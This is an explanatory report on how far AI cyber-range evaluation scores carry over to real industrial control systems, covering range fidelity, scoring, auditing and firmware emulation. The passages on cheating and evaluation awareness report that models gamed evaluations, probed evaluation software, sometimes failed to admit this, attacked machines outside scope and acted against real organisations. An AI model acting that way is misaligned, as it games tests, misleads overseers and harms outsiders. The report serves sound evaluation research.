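# How far results from simulated cyber ranges carry over to real industrial control systems and other device architectures

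## What a cyber range result is and what it can be taken to show

A cyber range is a closed computer network built to be attacked. Universities and companies train security staff on ranges, and evaluators now use them to measure how well AI models carry out cyberattacks. The evaluators connect a model to the range, give it an objective and record how far it gets. Some ranges imitate an office network, while others imitate an industrial control system (ICS), the computers, controllers and networks that run a physical process such as water treatment. Many engineers call the same equipment operational technology (OT), to distinguish it from office information technology (IT).

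A cyber range result is only indirect evidence about real plants. In a range, software may stand in for a controller, a few lines of arithmetic may simulate a tank of water, and a network built in months may represent one that grew over decades. A result *transfers* if it also holds in a setting other than the one that produced it. A single run can support several quite different claims, so anyone judging whether its result transfers must first specify which claim they mean.

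### From the office to the pump

At a water utility, for example, staff read email and send invoices on an ordinary office network. A firewall or gateway separates this from the control network. The top layer of the control network is the supervisory system, usually called SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), which collects readings from equipment across the site or region and lets operators send commands back. *From Plant to Lab* (Anagnostopoulou, Papaloukas and colleagues) describes the usual parts of a SCADA system. A central server gathers and stores the readings, a database called the historian keeps them for analysis, and an operator display, called the human-machine interface (HMI), shows the current values and the available commands.

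A small rugged computer called a programmable logic controller (PLC), not the operator display, reads the sensors and drives the motors and valves. *SoK* (López-Morales, Planta and colleagues, 2024), a review of 133 papers and reports on attacking and defending PLCs, describes the scan cycle, in which the PLC reads its sensor inputs, executes its control program once, updates its outputs and begins again. A cycle takes milliseconds, and its length should stay constant. If it runs too long, a watchdog timer puts the controller into a fault state. In the water utility, the control program might start the pump when the tank level falls below two metres and stop it at four. An engineer writes that program on a separate computer, the engineering station, and loads it onto the PLC.

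The control program runs on top of firmware, the software stored in the device that makes its hardware usable. Firmware is specific to a model and version, and it is where industrial equipment differs most from office equipment. López-Morales and colleagues call PLC architectures opaque and heterogeneous. One PLC may contain several pieces of firmware, manufacturers use different real-time operating systems, and Siemens, for example, compiles control programs into its own bytecode. Even two controllers of the same model can differ in ways that matter to an attacker if only one has been updated.

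### Why evaluators attack imitations, and how close the imitations get

Almost nobody will let an AI model attack a working plant, though that would be the direct way to find out whether it can disrupt one. Puys, Thevenon and colleagues, in *SCADA Cybersecurity Awareness and Teaching with Hardware-In-The-Loop Platforms*, cite the danger to people and the environment and the money a stoppage would cost. Anagnostopoulou and colleagues add that merely attempting some attacks slows a service or shuts it down, which operators of supervisory systems cannot tolerate for the sake of a test. Testers also cannot wait until the systems are idle, because they are, as PNNL's *Control Environment Laboratory Resource* puts it, "always on".

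So evaluators build imitations, which range from pure software to something close to a plant.

In a **simulated process**, a program calculates what the physical process would do. Puys and colleagues wrote one in Python that can reproduce various processes, including a standard chemical plant from the research literature. Their teaching example models a valve in a few lines of code. If the valve is open, the flow out equals the flow in, and otherwise it is zero. Real valves take time to close, and some leak or stick.

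An **emulated device** is software that imitates a device closely enough to answer its protocols or to run its firmware. IEC Server, a free tool that Anagnostopoulou and colleagues review, answers a standard telecontrol protocol as a field device would, but it contains no manufacturer's firmware. A model attacking it could therefore misuse the protocol but could not find a flaw in a manufacturer's firmware. WonderCloud, from Puys and colleagues, takes firmware from vendors' websites and runs it without the physical device, a technique known as rehosting.

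In a **hardware-in-the-loop** range, real controllers run against a simulated process. In WonderICS, a demonstrator that Puys and colleagues built, interface boards convert the simulator's numbers into input voltages for real PLCs and convert the PLCs' outputs back into numbers. Factory controllers mostly run cycles of 10 to 250 milliseconds, and an ordinary network link between simulator and board is fast enough for that. The link is too slow for a protective relay on the European grid, which samples its measurements every 250 microseconds, so the team generated those signals on the board itself. NLR's *Advanced Research on Integrated Energy Systems Cyber Range* describes a much larger platform that uses the same method to join grid-scale power hardware to emulated and simulated parts.

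In a **physical scale model**, real control equipment drives a real but small process. PNNL, a US national laboratory, has built several for the country's cybersecurity agency, using the kinds of control technology found in American infrastructure. Its engineers worked with industry partners to check the models' accuracy.

**Production equipment** is equipment in service at a working plant. Owners rarely allow tests on it, so the evidence tends to come from intrusions. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) describes one at the municipal water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. An attacker using Anthropic's Claude model tried to break into the utility's industrial gateway from the office network. The attempt failed, and the security company Dragos found no evidence that the attacker saw anything behind the gateway. An intrusion like this involves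 real equipment and real defences, but researchers cannot set the conditions or run repeated trials.

Fidelity, the closeness of an imitation to the real thing, only means something in a stated respect, so ranges don't fall on a single scale where higher is always better. A scale model with perfect controllers, for example, may have a much less realistic network than a software range with no controllers at all. Puys and colleagues describe a conflict that builders face. Realism requires real devices, which are expensive and which attacks can destroy, but realistic size requires a great many of them. Their own target was about a hundred devices and a thousand sensors and actuators. They also point out that a platform that only simulates its control devices cannot reproduce an attack that exploits a flaw in the real ones, which is the most important limit for interpreting AI results.

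### How an agent runs in a range, and how it is scored

Evaluators test an agent, which is a language model plus a scaffold, the program that lets the model issue commands and respond to their output. They set the starting position, the objective and a budget, normally a number of tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). A run is one attempt within that budget. Evaluators perform several runs because the same model can act differently each time.

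The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published one of the clearest examples of a cyber range result in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Its range "The Last Ones" simulates a company network. A full attack requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Each run could use up to 100 million tokens. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 runs and averaged 22 steps across all runs. The next best model averaged 16.

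Three of the ten runs completed all 32 steps, and the average across all ten was 22, so the other seven averaged about 18. The number of complete runs is the better measure of whether the model can take over such a network. The average is more useful for tracking progress because it can distinguish between models that never finish.

AISI's later range, Zero Energy, was harder. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes an office-type network with stronger security controls and no route planted by its builders. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the models started on an attacker's machine without a login for the network and had to recover the stored form of one administrator's password. They received no guidance beyond the objective. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity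 simulation*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs, GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol in none. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run lasted 15.4 hours and cost $168.

Zero Energy contains no industrial equipment, but it is useful here because AISI published many of the conditions behind the score. The models' safeguards against cyber misuse were off, and no security team, human or automated, responded to what the models did. One Windows protection was also off because it did not work well inside the range's virtual machines. Any of these conditions could have affected the score, so a result quoted without them is incomplete.

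### Four claims from one result

An invented case makes it easier to see what might transfer. Suppose a range contains an emulated pump controller, the P20, running firmware version 3.1 and connected to a simulated water tank. In 6 of 10 runs, an AI model finds a flaw in the firmware, writes an exploit (a piece of code that takes advantage of the flaw), gains control of the P20 and makes the simulated tank overflow. A reader could draw any of these conclusions:

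1. The exploit works on a physical P20 with firmware 3.1.
2. Other controllers have the same flaw.
3. The model could break into a controller that it has not met before.
4. A tank at a real waterworks would overflow.

The exploit is the easiest to check and probably the most fragile. It may depend on details of memory or timing that the emulator got slightly wrong, or that changed between firmware 3.1 and 3.2. A laboratory can find out whether it works, without using an AI model, by trying it on its own physical P20s with the relevant firmware versions.

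Whether other controllers share the flaw depends on their code. Products with different names may have a component in common. CODESYS, a software system that runs control programs on many makes of hardware, supports about a thousand device types from more than 500 manufacturers, as López-Morales and colleagues report. If the P20's flaw is in a shared component of that kind, it could also exist in equipment from companies that the range's builders never considered, but not if it is in code that only the P20 uses. The evidence has to come from the other devices' firmware. Once one run has exposed the flaw, further successful runs on the range add almost no evidence about other controllers.

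Six successes in ten attempts are evidence of how reliably this model beats the P20, but all ten are observations of one device. Supporting a claim about the model's ability against controllers in general requires testing it on controllers from other makers and with other firmware, preferably ones whose weaknesses were not described in its training text. A model might have this general ability even if its code crashes a physical P20, since it might work out why and write something else. An exploit that transfers perfectly doesn't establish the ability either, because the P20 may happen to have the one kind of flaw that the model is good at finding.

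Whether an overflow follows depends on the plant. A float switch wired directly to the pump might cut the power whatever the PLC commands, or an operator might notice and close a valve by hand. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026) reports a minor real example. The consulting firm Booz Allen let AI models attack a laboratory version of a manufacturing plant with real controllers. The models achieved all eight objectives, but in one run a local setting on the equipment blocked a motor start that a model had commanded remotely. Evidence on whether the invented waterworks would overflow would have to come from the plant's own drawings and protective devices, and from a process model that engineers had checked against the plant's behaviour.

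Each of the four claims can be false independently of the others. A headline such as "AI floods waterworks in test" makes all four at once. The invented result shows that this model, with this budget, could beat this emulated P20 more often than not, but it establishes none of the four claims for a real site.

### Construct validity and external validity

Psychologists and social scientists have long distinguished two ways a sound test can mislead. It can lack *construct validity*, meaning that it does not measure the ability it is said to measure, or *external validity*, meaning that its result does not hold for systems, devices and conditions that nobody tested.

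A study by Frenos, a company that sells industrial security products, shows why construct validity comes first. As reported in Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts*, Frenos ran 16,980 tests on ten AI models, and the three best produced workable plans for attacking water and power systems in 89.5% to 92.9% of attempts. The tests scored plans, and Frenos said that the models sometimes left out critical steps or assumed access they did not have. It also said that the study did not show an ability to choose targets or carry out attacks without human direction. The figure may be a good measure of planning from supplied information, but it has poor construct validity as a measure of attacking a waterworks, and more tests of the same kind would not fix that.

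Problems of this sort can also get into a range by accident. In Zero Energy, a router configuration error let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. AISI acknowledged that the models had started from assumed compromise. The runs therefore measured what a model can do once it has a way into the internal network, and they are weak evidence about getting in from outside. AISI plans to test the two starting positions separately. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, from the research organisation RAND, reports that one model took advantage of progress a different model had already made on the same target. Evaluators who do not restore the range between runs may credit one model with another's work.

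Most of the public argument about Zero Energy has been about external validity. The simulated network was small and had no real users, none of the old equipment that real organisations accumulate and none of the cloud services that most companies now rely on. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, and said it was no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. He also said that the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones.

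A real plant can be harder to attack than a range in one respect and easier in another. People tend to assume that it is harder, and so treat a range score as an upper limit on what would happen outside. That assumption is reasonable for active defence. AISI wrote that its earlier ranges lacked defenders and did not penalise models for setting off alarms, and RAND has called for evaluations that include active defenders. For patches, passwords and forgotten machines, the assumption may well be wrong. The range score alone does not show which difference has the larger effect.

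### Why a success and a failure do not weigh the same

When a model completes a range, it shows that the task was possible under that range's conditions. Those include accidental conditions, so the Zero Energy successes have been shown only for a network with that router error. AISI treats its results as a minimum, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, because a better scaffold, a larger budget or a human helper might get the same model further.

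A failure has many more possible explanations. Industrial ranges are especially exposed to one of them, because an agent often has to cross an office network before it meets a controller. For a model that has to do both,

P(control of the PLC) = P(reaching the PLC) × P(control, once reached).

If no run reaches the PLC, every run fails, and the results don't show whether the model is good or bad at attacking controllers. The first version of Mythos Preview failed AISI's industrial range, Cooling Tower, but it got stuck in the IT sections, so AISI declined to conclude that the model was bad at attacking OT. A success doesn't have this ambiguity, because the model must have both reached the PLC and attacked it.

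A model may also fail because its token budget runs out. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* covers a set of shorter tasks on which AISI capped each attempt at 2.5 million tokens to keep results comparable over the years. Six of the tasks would take a human expert more than eight hours. Under the cap, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of these six on every attempt. Without the cap, it solved the sixth on every attempt too. Its failures on that task under the cap were due to running out of tokens, but someone who saw only the capped score might have attributed them to a missing skill.

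The range itself can also account for a failed run. One of the GPT-6 Astra runs on Zero Energy ended early because of an unrelated infrastructure fault, and AISI reasonably left it out of the count. When the builders plant no route, as in Zero Energy, nobody can be sure that one exists until somebody gets through. If GPT-5.6 Sol had been the only model tested, its zero could have meant either that the model was weak or that the task was impossible. Astra's successes showed that the range was solvable, so Sol's failure is evidence of Sol's limits, at least with the scaffold and budget it had.

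A model's failure against one target is also weak evidence that the same model will fail against another. The security firm Irregular reported in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the capabilities it saw did not extend to successful attacks on fully hardened targets. In AISI's tests, the same model took over a network that AISI also called hardened. The two findings are compatible because the targets were different and "hardened" has no agreed measure. But a plant owner reassured by Irregular's finding would have been relying on the model's failure against other people's targets.

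With extra work, an evaluator can make a failure more informative. They can show that a human or another model can finish the range, raise the token budget until more tokens no longer improve the result, and start some runs past the step where the agent gets stuck. In an industrial range, that would mean starting the agent at a point in the network next to the controller. If the agent still fails there, with time and tokens left, on a controller that others have compromised, the failure shows that it has difficulty with the controller itself.

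## Finding out what the range tested

To audit a range result, the auditor starts with the range's list of steps and notes what kind of equipment each step involves, how many runs reached it and how many got past it. The auditor then notes the route the model took and anything the range left out or simulated inaccurately. The range's design, the log of each run and the scoring rules are enough to do this without access to the model.

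Take the invented P20 range again, and suppose that a second, weaker model attempts it ten times. The range has six steps:

| Step | Equipment | Runs that reached it | Runs that completed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find other machines on the office network | Office IT | 10 | 10 |
| Take over an office computer | Office IT | 10 | 8 |
| Obtain an engineer's login | Office IT | 8 | 3 |
| Enter the control network | Gateway | 3 | 3 |
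| Take control of the P20 | Industrial | 3 | 3 |
| Overfill the simulated tank | Industrial | 3 | 2 |

The model finished 2 of 10 runs and completed 2.9 of 6 steps on average. Either figure alone makes it look poor at attacking waterworks and would mislead a plant owner about which part of the attack it found hard. Five of the eight failures happened at the engineer's login, and the model took control of the P20 all three times it got near one. Three attempts are too few to establish a rate, and they may overstate the model's ability, since a run that gets through the office quickly has more of its token budget left for the controller.

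The builders of a range choose how to divide it into steps. Ghanem (2025) explained in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that evaluators can score an agent against predetermined checkpoints, or have automatic graders read the log and summarise where the agent got stuck. A step has no fixed size. AISI divided The Last Ones into 32 steps and its industrial range into seven, so an average of 22 steps completed on the first and three on the second would not show which range was easier for the model.

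Ghanem also said that AISI had relied on capture-the-flag tasks, in which an agent has to find a hidden string on a vulnerable server. These are easy to grade, but they typically consist of a few Linux machines on a flat network, where every machine can reach the others. AISI wanted its ranges to have separate network segments, several operating systems, dead ends and security monitoring. It also wanted to score effects other than finding a string. For an industrial range, that could mean emulating part of a PLC to see whether the agent can affect it. The emulation may introduce errors, even when every step on the list looks right.

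It is easy to check whether The Last Ones tests industrial systems. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* describes a range of four subnets and around 20 machines, where the agent must start without a login and reach a protected database. The range imitates a company network, so none of its 32 steps provides evidence about industrial controllers.

### Cooling Tower

Cooling Tower is AISI's simulated attack on an industrial control system. Its seven steps begin in office IT and later reach the control system. AISI does not state in its blog posts how many steps belong to each part, and refers readers to a separate paper for details of the range. But it did report roughly where the failed runs stopped, which is enough to interpret the early scores.

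Mythos Preview failed in the IT sections in April 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 failed soon afterwards, also on the upstream IT steps, according to The Decoder. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* noted that no model had completed the range at that point. In a table like the one for the P20, both models' runs would end in the office rows. Their failures therefore don't show that AI was much worse at attacking industrial systems than offices, though readers could easily have thought so, since both models had finished The Last Ones at least twice in ten attempts.

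In May, AISI reported that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview had finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 runs. If the model followed the intended route, it completed the industrial steps at least three times. Its observed success rate on those steps could be anywhere from 30%, if all ten runs reached the control system, to 100%, if only the three successful runs did. AISI could settle this by publishing the number of runs that got through the IT sections.

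The improvement between April and May doesn't show that the newer checkpoint was better at attacking controllers either. It also finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs, compared with 3 for the older one. A model that could already do the industrial steps would have started to finish Cooling Tower after improving only on office networks.

AISI described both ranges as small and undefended, with the attacker already inside the network. So the May result is evidence that one model, starting with access to an undefended office network, could sometimes reach a simulated industrial objective, which is still far more than anyone could infer from the April result.

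Anyone who quotes these scores should also give the date and the checkpoint. The first reports of GPT-5.5's evaluation gave its score on The Last Ones as 2 of 10 runs, while AISI's May post gave 3 of 10 without explaining the difference. With only ten runs, a difference of one changes the score by ten percentage points.

As of late October 2026, none of the titles on AISI's list of blog posts mentioned a later Cooling Tower result, even for GPT-6 Astra, which did very well on the institute's hardest office network. The successes on record from May are three runs by one checkpoint of an older model.

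### Checking the route

A completed run shows only that the scorer registered success. The model may have carried out each step as the builders intended, or it may have bypassed some of them.

Attempts to get around a task are common. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as an action outside a task's scope or against its rules that reaches the goal by a shortcut. AISI had a language model read the full logs of its cyber evaluations and mark such actions. Every model in the analysis attempted to cheat in some runs, although nobody had prompted it to. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that the rate of attempts ranged from 7.8% of runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475). These figures are probably underestimates, because the monitoring model can miss cases. The models searched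 the internet for solutions, attacked machines that were not part of the target and probed the evaluation software for the answer.

Those rates include failed attempts, which don't raise a score. AISI staff read the logs by hand before publishing capability results, and AISI wrote that, to the best of its knowledge, none of its reported results involved successful cheating. That statement presumably covers the three Cooling Tower runs.

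But a model can stay within the rules and still take a route the builders didn't intend. Suppose someone has mistakenly left the controller in the P20 range reachable from the office network. A model that notices this and attacks the controller directly has not cheated, since the controller is its target. But it has skipped the engineer's login and the gateway, so its success doesn't show whether it could get past either. If it instead finds the file where the scorer looks up the tank level and changes the number, it has skipped the industrial steps as well. AISI's May post on Cooling Tower gives the number of completed runs but doesn't describe the route, and the 30% to 100% range holds only if all three completed runs went through the control system as intended.

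Asking a model whether it cheated is not a reliable check. In AISI's experiments, models did not consistently admit to attempted cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half of the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention it either. For an industrial range, better evidence comes from logs that the agent doesn't control, namely the controller's log of changes to its program or outputs and the simulator's log of what the process did. If the scorer's file records a tank overflow but the simulator's log doesn't, the run should not count.

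An agent can also leave the range. AISI disclosed that some agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during an exercise that tested seven models on two ranges over 122 runs. That was mainly a safety failure, but it also creates a measurement problem, because once an agent can draw on the outside world, its score no longer depends only on the network the builders designed.

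### Zero Energy, which has no industrial equipment

Zero Energy, whose results AISI published in December 2026, simulates the network of a fictional research company. It is not an ICS range, but its faults are unusually well documented, which makes it good for practicing an audit.

AISI built the network over five months with the security company SpecterOps. Help Net Security describes the network as having three separate "forests", for corporate work, system management and research. A forest is a self-contained set of accounts and permissions in Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing them. Taking over the corporate computers doesn't give an attacker the same control over the research systems. Administrators use a dedicated workstation, internal traffic is signed or encrypted, and software on the machines blocks known kinds of attack.

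The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the range's design and did not find a complete path to the objective, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. AISI expected that no model released in 2026 would solve the range. The two Astra models then solved it in every completed run.

AISI's review had missed the router error. According to AISI's technical report, as quoted by Help Net Security, the error let a model make its connections appear to come from inside the range. The models therefore attacked an easier network than the one the experts thought they were reviewing, so the failed prediction is weaker evidence of a surprising jump in ability than it first appears.

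But the error can't explain the whole result. After reaching the hardened services, the models still had to break into them without a login, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, apparently with the same advantage. AISI reported that the Astra models formed hypotheses about the services, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools, which it had not seen on earlier ranges. The obvious next test is to run the same models with the router fixed.

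The Windows protection was missing because of how AISI builds its ranges. In 2025, Ghanem described how AISI runs many virtual machines on a powerful physical server, which lets it set up firewalls, mix operating systems and safely install software with known flaws. But Windows also uses virtualisation for its own security. One such feature, Credential Guard, keeps login secrets from an attacker who already controls the machine, and it was among the protections AISI had to turn off. The models had to recover a stored form of a password, and the absence of Credential Guard probably made that easier. How much easier depends on where the models got the secrets they used in each run, which an auditor could find in the logs.

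The range's software was also last patched before September 2026, while AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November. Any flaws that software makers had fixed in between were still open. But the models had no internet access, so they could not look up recently discovered flaws the way a real attacker would.

The test stopped when a model recovered the password hash. TecnoAndroid's *GPT 6.2 Astra buca una rete protetta in 5 ore* points out that AISI did not check whether the models could go on to steal data or damage systems. There is therefore good evidence that Zero Energy tested whether a model inside the network, without a login, could gain administrative control of the research systems. It did not test entry from outside, damage or anything industrial.

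This is still relevant to how an attacker would reach the controllers in an industrial plant. A model that can take over a hardened office network would probably get through the IT sections of Cooling Tower more often than Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 did. It would then have more chances to attack the controllers, and its industrial score would finally depend on how well it attacks them. Zero Energy could not have shown whether the Astra models are any good at that.

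### AgentCyberRange, honeypots and hints

AISI's published scores mostly come from one fixed set of conditions at a time. In *AGENTCYBERRANGE*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) at Fudan University built ranges that let them vary how much the agent knows. These ranges also model company networks rather than industrial plants, but an industrial range could use the same design.

One part of AgentCyberRange contains 15 real web applications with 110 vulnerabilities, which the agent has to find and exploit from outside. Some of the vulnerabilities were previously unknown, some were public, and the team inserted the others. The other part contains eight company-like networks with 156 internal machines, where the agent starts from an entry point and tries to spread. The team's software resets the target between runs so that no agent benefits from another's progress. A separate program checks every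 claimed success against evidence from the running system.

The team tested six AI systems with matching prompts and step limits. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, running in the company's Codex coding agent, did best, solving 16.1% of the web tasks and 31.7% of the network tasks. With more concrete hints, it solved 33.0% and 46.3%.

The hints come in levels. For a web application, the agent first gets only the address, then also the pages that contain vulnerabilities, then also the type of each vulnerability. For a network, the levels add a map and then specific known flaws. Because the target stays the same, comparing scores across levels shows how much of the difficulty lies in finding a weakness and how much in using it. The web score roughly doubled with hints, so finding the weak points was a large part of the problem. But the best system still failed two thirds of the tasks when it had been told much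 of what to look for. An ICS evaluator could do something similar by first giving the agent access to only the office network, then a map of the control network, then a starting position beside the controller.

Some of the networks contain honeypots, decoy machines with no legitimate users, so any contact with one suggests an intruder. Others run defensive software or have a monitoring operator who reacts to suspicious behaviour. Liu and colleagues found that the AI systems triggered honeypots and left warning signs, although they also altered their attack code to get past defences on individual machines. If the score counts only machines taken over, a run that touches a honeypot in its first minute can score the same as one that never does. On an industrial range, the log should record whether the first alarm came before or after the agent reached the controller, because an operator who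 receives it in time may be able to cut the connection.

Results also varied between repeated runs. The team made three independent runs at each step budget and reported the average and the range from best to worst. Three runs give only a rough idea of the spread, but reporting it is more useful than publishing the best run alone, which would make an unreliable agent look dependable.

The score also left out some successes. The AI systems found valid vulnerabilities that were not on the team's list, including a previously unknown flaw in ComfyUI, a popular open-source program. An evaluator who counts only the listed flaws will underrate a model that finds others. This could easily happen on a range containing real firmware, which nobody has searched completely.

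GPT-5.5 is from spring 2026 and the Astra models are newer, so these percentages probably understate what the best systems can now do. The comparison between hint levels will likely stay useful longer than the scores.

### Which way the conditions push the score

Models score higher on ranges without defenders, and this effect may be growing. In tests of individual skills, Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only 52% on evading detection, up from 51%. If models improve faster at exploiting vulnerabilities than at evading detection, scores from undefended ranges will increasingly overstate what they could do against an active security team.

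GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on Zero Energy took between 5 hours 18 minutes and almost 59 hours. That would give a round-the-clock security team a fair chance to intervene, but it might be no obstacle at a utility where nobody reads alerts over the weekend. According to Diario TI, Haigh thought such attacks would be detectable, but that detection would help only if defenders reacted in time.

A model that is noisy on an undefended range may still be capable of stealth, since it had no reason to avoid detection there. To measure stealth, evaluators need to add defenders, tell the model that detection counts against it, and run the test again.

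Planted flaws also raise the score because they guarantee that a route exists, whereas an attacker on a real network may spend days on a dead end. Builders are likely to choose well-known kinds of flaws, which a model has probably read about in training. Liu and colleagues left out vulnerabilities that an outsider could not reasonably discover. That is fair to the agents, but the 16.1% score therefore covers only discoverable flaws, not all the flaws in such applications. Zero Energy avoids the planted route, but this makes a failure harder to interpret.

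A tidy simulated network may instead be harder to attack than a real one, because builders who set up twenty machines from scratch do not leave behind a forgotten server from 2009 or a retired employee's account for an attacker to use. Haigh thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own.

An agent that starts inside the network scores higher than one attacking from outside, because it doesn't have to break in first. Ghanem said in 2025 that all of AISI's ranges started this way. This is sensible when the test is about what happens after a break-in. Anyone reporting a result from an industrial range should specify which network the agent started in, because a foothold in the office network gives a very different advantage from one beside the controller.

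Token budgets lower the score. Mythos Preview was still improving on The Last Ones at AISI's limit of 100 million tokens, and AISI expected further gains above it. Token budgets can also make comparisons between models less reliable. AISI gave some older models fifteen runs up to 10 million tokens but only five up to 100 million, so their results above 10 million depend on a third as many runs. AISI capped the two oldest models in the comparison at 10 million, which may explain part of the apparent gap between old and new models.

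A larger token budget also means more activity, which gives defenders more to notice. On an undefended range, extra tokens help the attacker without this risk. How much they would help at a monitored plant is unknown, and evaluators can only find out by varying the budget and the defences together.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may also detect that it is in a range and behave differently as a result. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. It threatens construct validity because the score then partly reflects how the model responds to being tested.

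Agents can learn a lot about where they are being run. AISI put OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, in a closed environment on its research platform and tried to hide the setting. The agent still identified AISI by name, inferred who one of the human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. The cheating attempts also suggest that models can pick up on their setting, since a model that probes the evaluation software for an answer is acting as though it is being evaluated.

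Recognising a range could lower or raise a model's score. A model that suspects a test of dangerous abilities might refuse or hold back, and the evaluators would then underestimate it. But capture-the-flag exercises normally have a solution, and a model that assumes one exists has good reason to keep trying when a real attacker might give up. It may also guess that an oddly exposed service is there for it to find, or attack more recklessly because it believes that no real equipment is at risk. AISI once misconfigured a task so that no legitimate solution existed, and the model went as far as running code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. This doesn't prove that the model knew it was in a test, but it shows how far an agent may go to find a solution.

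Industrial ranges may be particularly easy to recognise as simulations. A simulated tank can produce readings that are too smooth, and a data historian that should hold ten years of data may hold two days. Builders can add sensor noise and plausible historical data, but they have no direct way to tell whether the model still recognises the simulation. Any mention of a test in its written reasoning is useful evidence, but the absence of one proves little, because models in AISI's study often cheated without mentioning it in their reasoning. A more informative experiment would run the same agent on two copies of the range, one with the obvious signs removed and one with a plain statement that it is an exercise. Different scores would show that awareness affects the result, while matching scores could mean either that awareness has no effect or that the model recognised both copies as exercises.

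## Checking an emulated device against the real one

Suppose an audit of the P20 range finds nothing wrong. The model took the intended route, didn't cheat and gained control of the emulated controller. The model still attacked a program running on a server. Its exploit will work on a physical P20 only if the program and the device behave alike in the respects the exploit relies on, and that depends largely on how the builders made the emulator.

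### Running firmware without its device

To rehost a controller, the builders first need its firmware. Manufacturers often publish it as an update file, which the builders unpack to get the operating system, the manufacturer's programs and the default settings. Sometimes the builders can copy the software from a device instead. In *IFFSET*, Tychalas and Maniatakos copied the file system and information about the kernel (the core of the operating system) from a live PLC without interrupting the process it controlled, then ran the copy on a desktop computer.

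The firmware then needs the right processor. Most servers have x86 processors, which cannot directly execute instructions written for the ARM or MIPS processors in many small devices. An emulator such as QEMU translates the instructions as the firmware runs, but the builders have to specify the exact processor model. *FirmCure* (Hong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a WAVLINK device whose kernel crashed at start-up because QEMU's settings did not name the correct model.

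The next thing to check is the memory layout. In a small controller, the program, the working memory and the peripherals all share one set of addresses, each at a fixed place (Hofhammer, Wang and colleagues, *EmbedFuzz*, 2024). Peripherals are the parts around the processor, such as the clock, the network chip and the sensor inputs. To get the tank level, the P20's firmware would read a particular address, where a chip supplies the sensor's voltage as a number. If the emulator has nothing at that address, the firmware may crash, and if it has ordinary memory there, the firmware may always read the tank as empty.

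The builders of an emulated device have to supply a stand-in for each peripheral that the firmware uses, and often for stored settings as well. Shen, Zhang and Xu (2026) note in *FirmPilot* that a missing setting can keep a device's web server switched off even after the kernel has started and the network works. Hong and colleagues examined a TP-Link camera whose firmware waited in an endless loop for a marker file that never appeared, and creating the file ended the loop. In a Tenda router, one program quit early because its hardware was absent, and the suggested repair was to skip the call to it.

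Each repair tends to expose the next problem, so builders repeatedly run the firmware, read its error messages and change something. Each repair also replaces hardware or a stored value from the real device with a guess. Builders should list these guesses so they know which exploits pass through a repaired part and need checking on a physical device first.

PLCs add a difficulty that cameras and routers don't have. Tychalas, Benkraouda and Maniatakos found in *ICSFuzz* that control programs built with CODESYS cannot run by themselves. A separate program on the PLC loads them, schedules them and passes them readings from the input hardware, all within strict time limits. An emulator that starts the P20's firmware but supplies no changing tank level would therefore leave much of the control program idle. Emulators normally get these readings from a simulated physical process, which can have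 errors.

### What is real and what is invented

There are several ways to provide the missing hardware, and they differ in how much of the original device survives.

| Method | What remains from the real device | What the builders supply |
|---|---|---|
| Full emulation | The manufacturer's programs, sometimes the kernel | Processor, peripherals, missing settings and often the kernel |
| Partial emulation with forwarding | The firmware and the physical peripherals | Processor and the link to the peripherals |
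| Porting to another board | Most of the firmware | Processor, hardware start-up code and drivers |
| Protocol imitation | Recorded or copied replies | All of the software |

**Full emulation** needs no physical device, so builders can run hundreds of copies, but it may not run all of the device's original software. Firmadyne and FirmAE, two widely used systems for Linux firmware, replace the original kernel with a prepared one that resembles it, according to Hong and colleagues. The emulated copy can still have a flaw from the manufacturer's web server, but it won't have the original kernel's flaws and may have others that the device never had. Other systems, such as FirmSolo, adapt the kernel to the original's configuration instead, which takes more work.

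**Forwarding** runs the firmware in an emulator but passes each peripheral access to a real device through a debugging port. Firmware researchers call this "hardware in the loop", though here the term means connecting an emulated processor to real peripherals, rather than a whole controller to a simulated process. Hofhammer and colleagues consider it usually the most accurate way to handle peripherals. But it needs one physical device for every running copy of the firmware, and the link slows everything down. Many devices have no usable debugging port, and forwarding has trouble with interrupts, the signals hardware uses to make the processor pause and respond to an event.

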